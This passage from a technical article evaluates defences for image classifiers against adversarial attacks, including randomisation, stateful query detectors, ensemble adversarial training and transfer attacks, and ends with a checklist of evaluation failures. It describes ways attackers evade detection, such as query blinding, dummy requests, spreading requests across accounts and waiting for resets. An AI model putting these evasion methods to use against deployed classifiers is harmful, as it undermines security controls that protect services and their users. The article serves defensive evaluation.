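Randomisation cut the success rate by nearly half at the smallest budget and by about a third at the largest, which is a substantial gain for a simple measure. An attacker who can wait for 21 resets still succeeds on about half of the pictures, but only at a budget where the distortion is easier to see. The budget and the number of runs rose together, so the last two rows don't show how much each contributed.

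Part of the gain also disappears against a stronger attack. When the attacker sent 5,000 requests per run instead of 700 and adjusted the attack to the randomisation, single-run success at the smallest budget rose from 11% to 17%. A company that wants to use the measure should repeat the accuracy and false alarm tests with it switched on, because random cropping can remove the object that a customer wants identified.

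### What no request history can show

Transfer attacks don't leave a series of requests to detect, so Chen and colleagues relied on ensemble adversarial training to stop them. This method trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other models as well as for itself. They tested it on examples made for a model not used in the training. The single-step attack follows the slope of the model's loss once, while the Carlini–Wagner attack refines its example over many steps.

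| | Ordinary classifier | After ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered pictures | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Single-step attack, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, chosen wrong label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

The 14.4% in the second row is almost the same as the error rate on unaltered pictures. If the attack figures include pictures that the classifier would have got wrong anyway, these transfer attacks caused almost no extra errors in the trained classifier.

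However, the classifier then makes almost twice as many mistakes on legitimate requests, an extra 68,000 per million. The detector's false alarm rate of 0.1% adds only 1,000 per million. The test was easier for the defence because the training examples came from the same single-step method as one of the attacks and from models closely related to the attacker's. But the attacker's model had learned from the same data as the target, which made the test harder.

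The two defences seem to work together. Chen and colleagues still detected query-based attacks hundreds of times on the trained classifier, and the best NES attack succeeded in only 17% of trials. Li and colleagues combined Blacklight with a similar form of training and report that an attack using a substitute model never succeeded and that detection stayed the same. Neither result covers transfer attacks developed since. According to Ali and colleagues, nobody has yet systematically tested stateful detectors against transfer attacks.

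An attacker can also search offline with a stolen model, whether its parameters leaked or the attacker reconstructed them from the classifier's answers. Reconstruction leaves requests in the log, and PRADA, the model-theft detector mentioned earlier, looks for them. But Chen and colleagues note that PRADA measures distances on raw pixels, which makes it vulnerable to query blinding, and that an attacker can add dummy requests to make the distances look normal.

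Finally, some attackers are content with any error. They don't need a particular picture to get the wrong label, so they can send different natural pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. With an error rate of 8%, this takes about

1 / 0.08 = 12.5

pictures on average, or 13 as Chen and colleagues put it. The pictures have nothing in common, so even a perfect similarity measure finds no match. Ensemble adversarial training makes this attack easier, because at an error rate of 14.6% the average falls to about seven. Only a more accurate classifier helps, or a rule that a single verdict is never enough for an important decision.

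### A checklist of failures

| Failure | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| The threshold comes from shuffled test pictures | Almost no false alarms in the test, then many on video, repeated uploads or similar-looking signs |
| The detector notices attacks without stopping them | It detects every attack, but coverage is a few per cent and success stays high with refusals switched on |
| Short attacks finish too early to be caught | Overall coverage is high, but coverage of the successful attacks is low |
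| The history covers only one account | Success rises sharply when the same requests come from more accounts |
| Resets give the attacker a fresh start | Success climbs with every additional run |
| A disguise hides the similarity | The alarm rate falls well below that for the undisguised attack, while success holds up |
| The detector suits only one distance measure or budget | Success is near zero under one limit and high under another |
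| Security depends on a secret setting | Success jumps once the attacker knows the setting |
| The test attack is too weak | It also fails against an unprotected classifier, or against a detector that other researchers have beaten |
| The test is too small | Repeating it with new pictures changes the result noticeably |
| The classifier is wrong without any attack | Many successes come on the first request, and the control run has just as many |
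| The search took place elsewhere | The classifier gives wrong verdicts on pictures with no related requests in the history |
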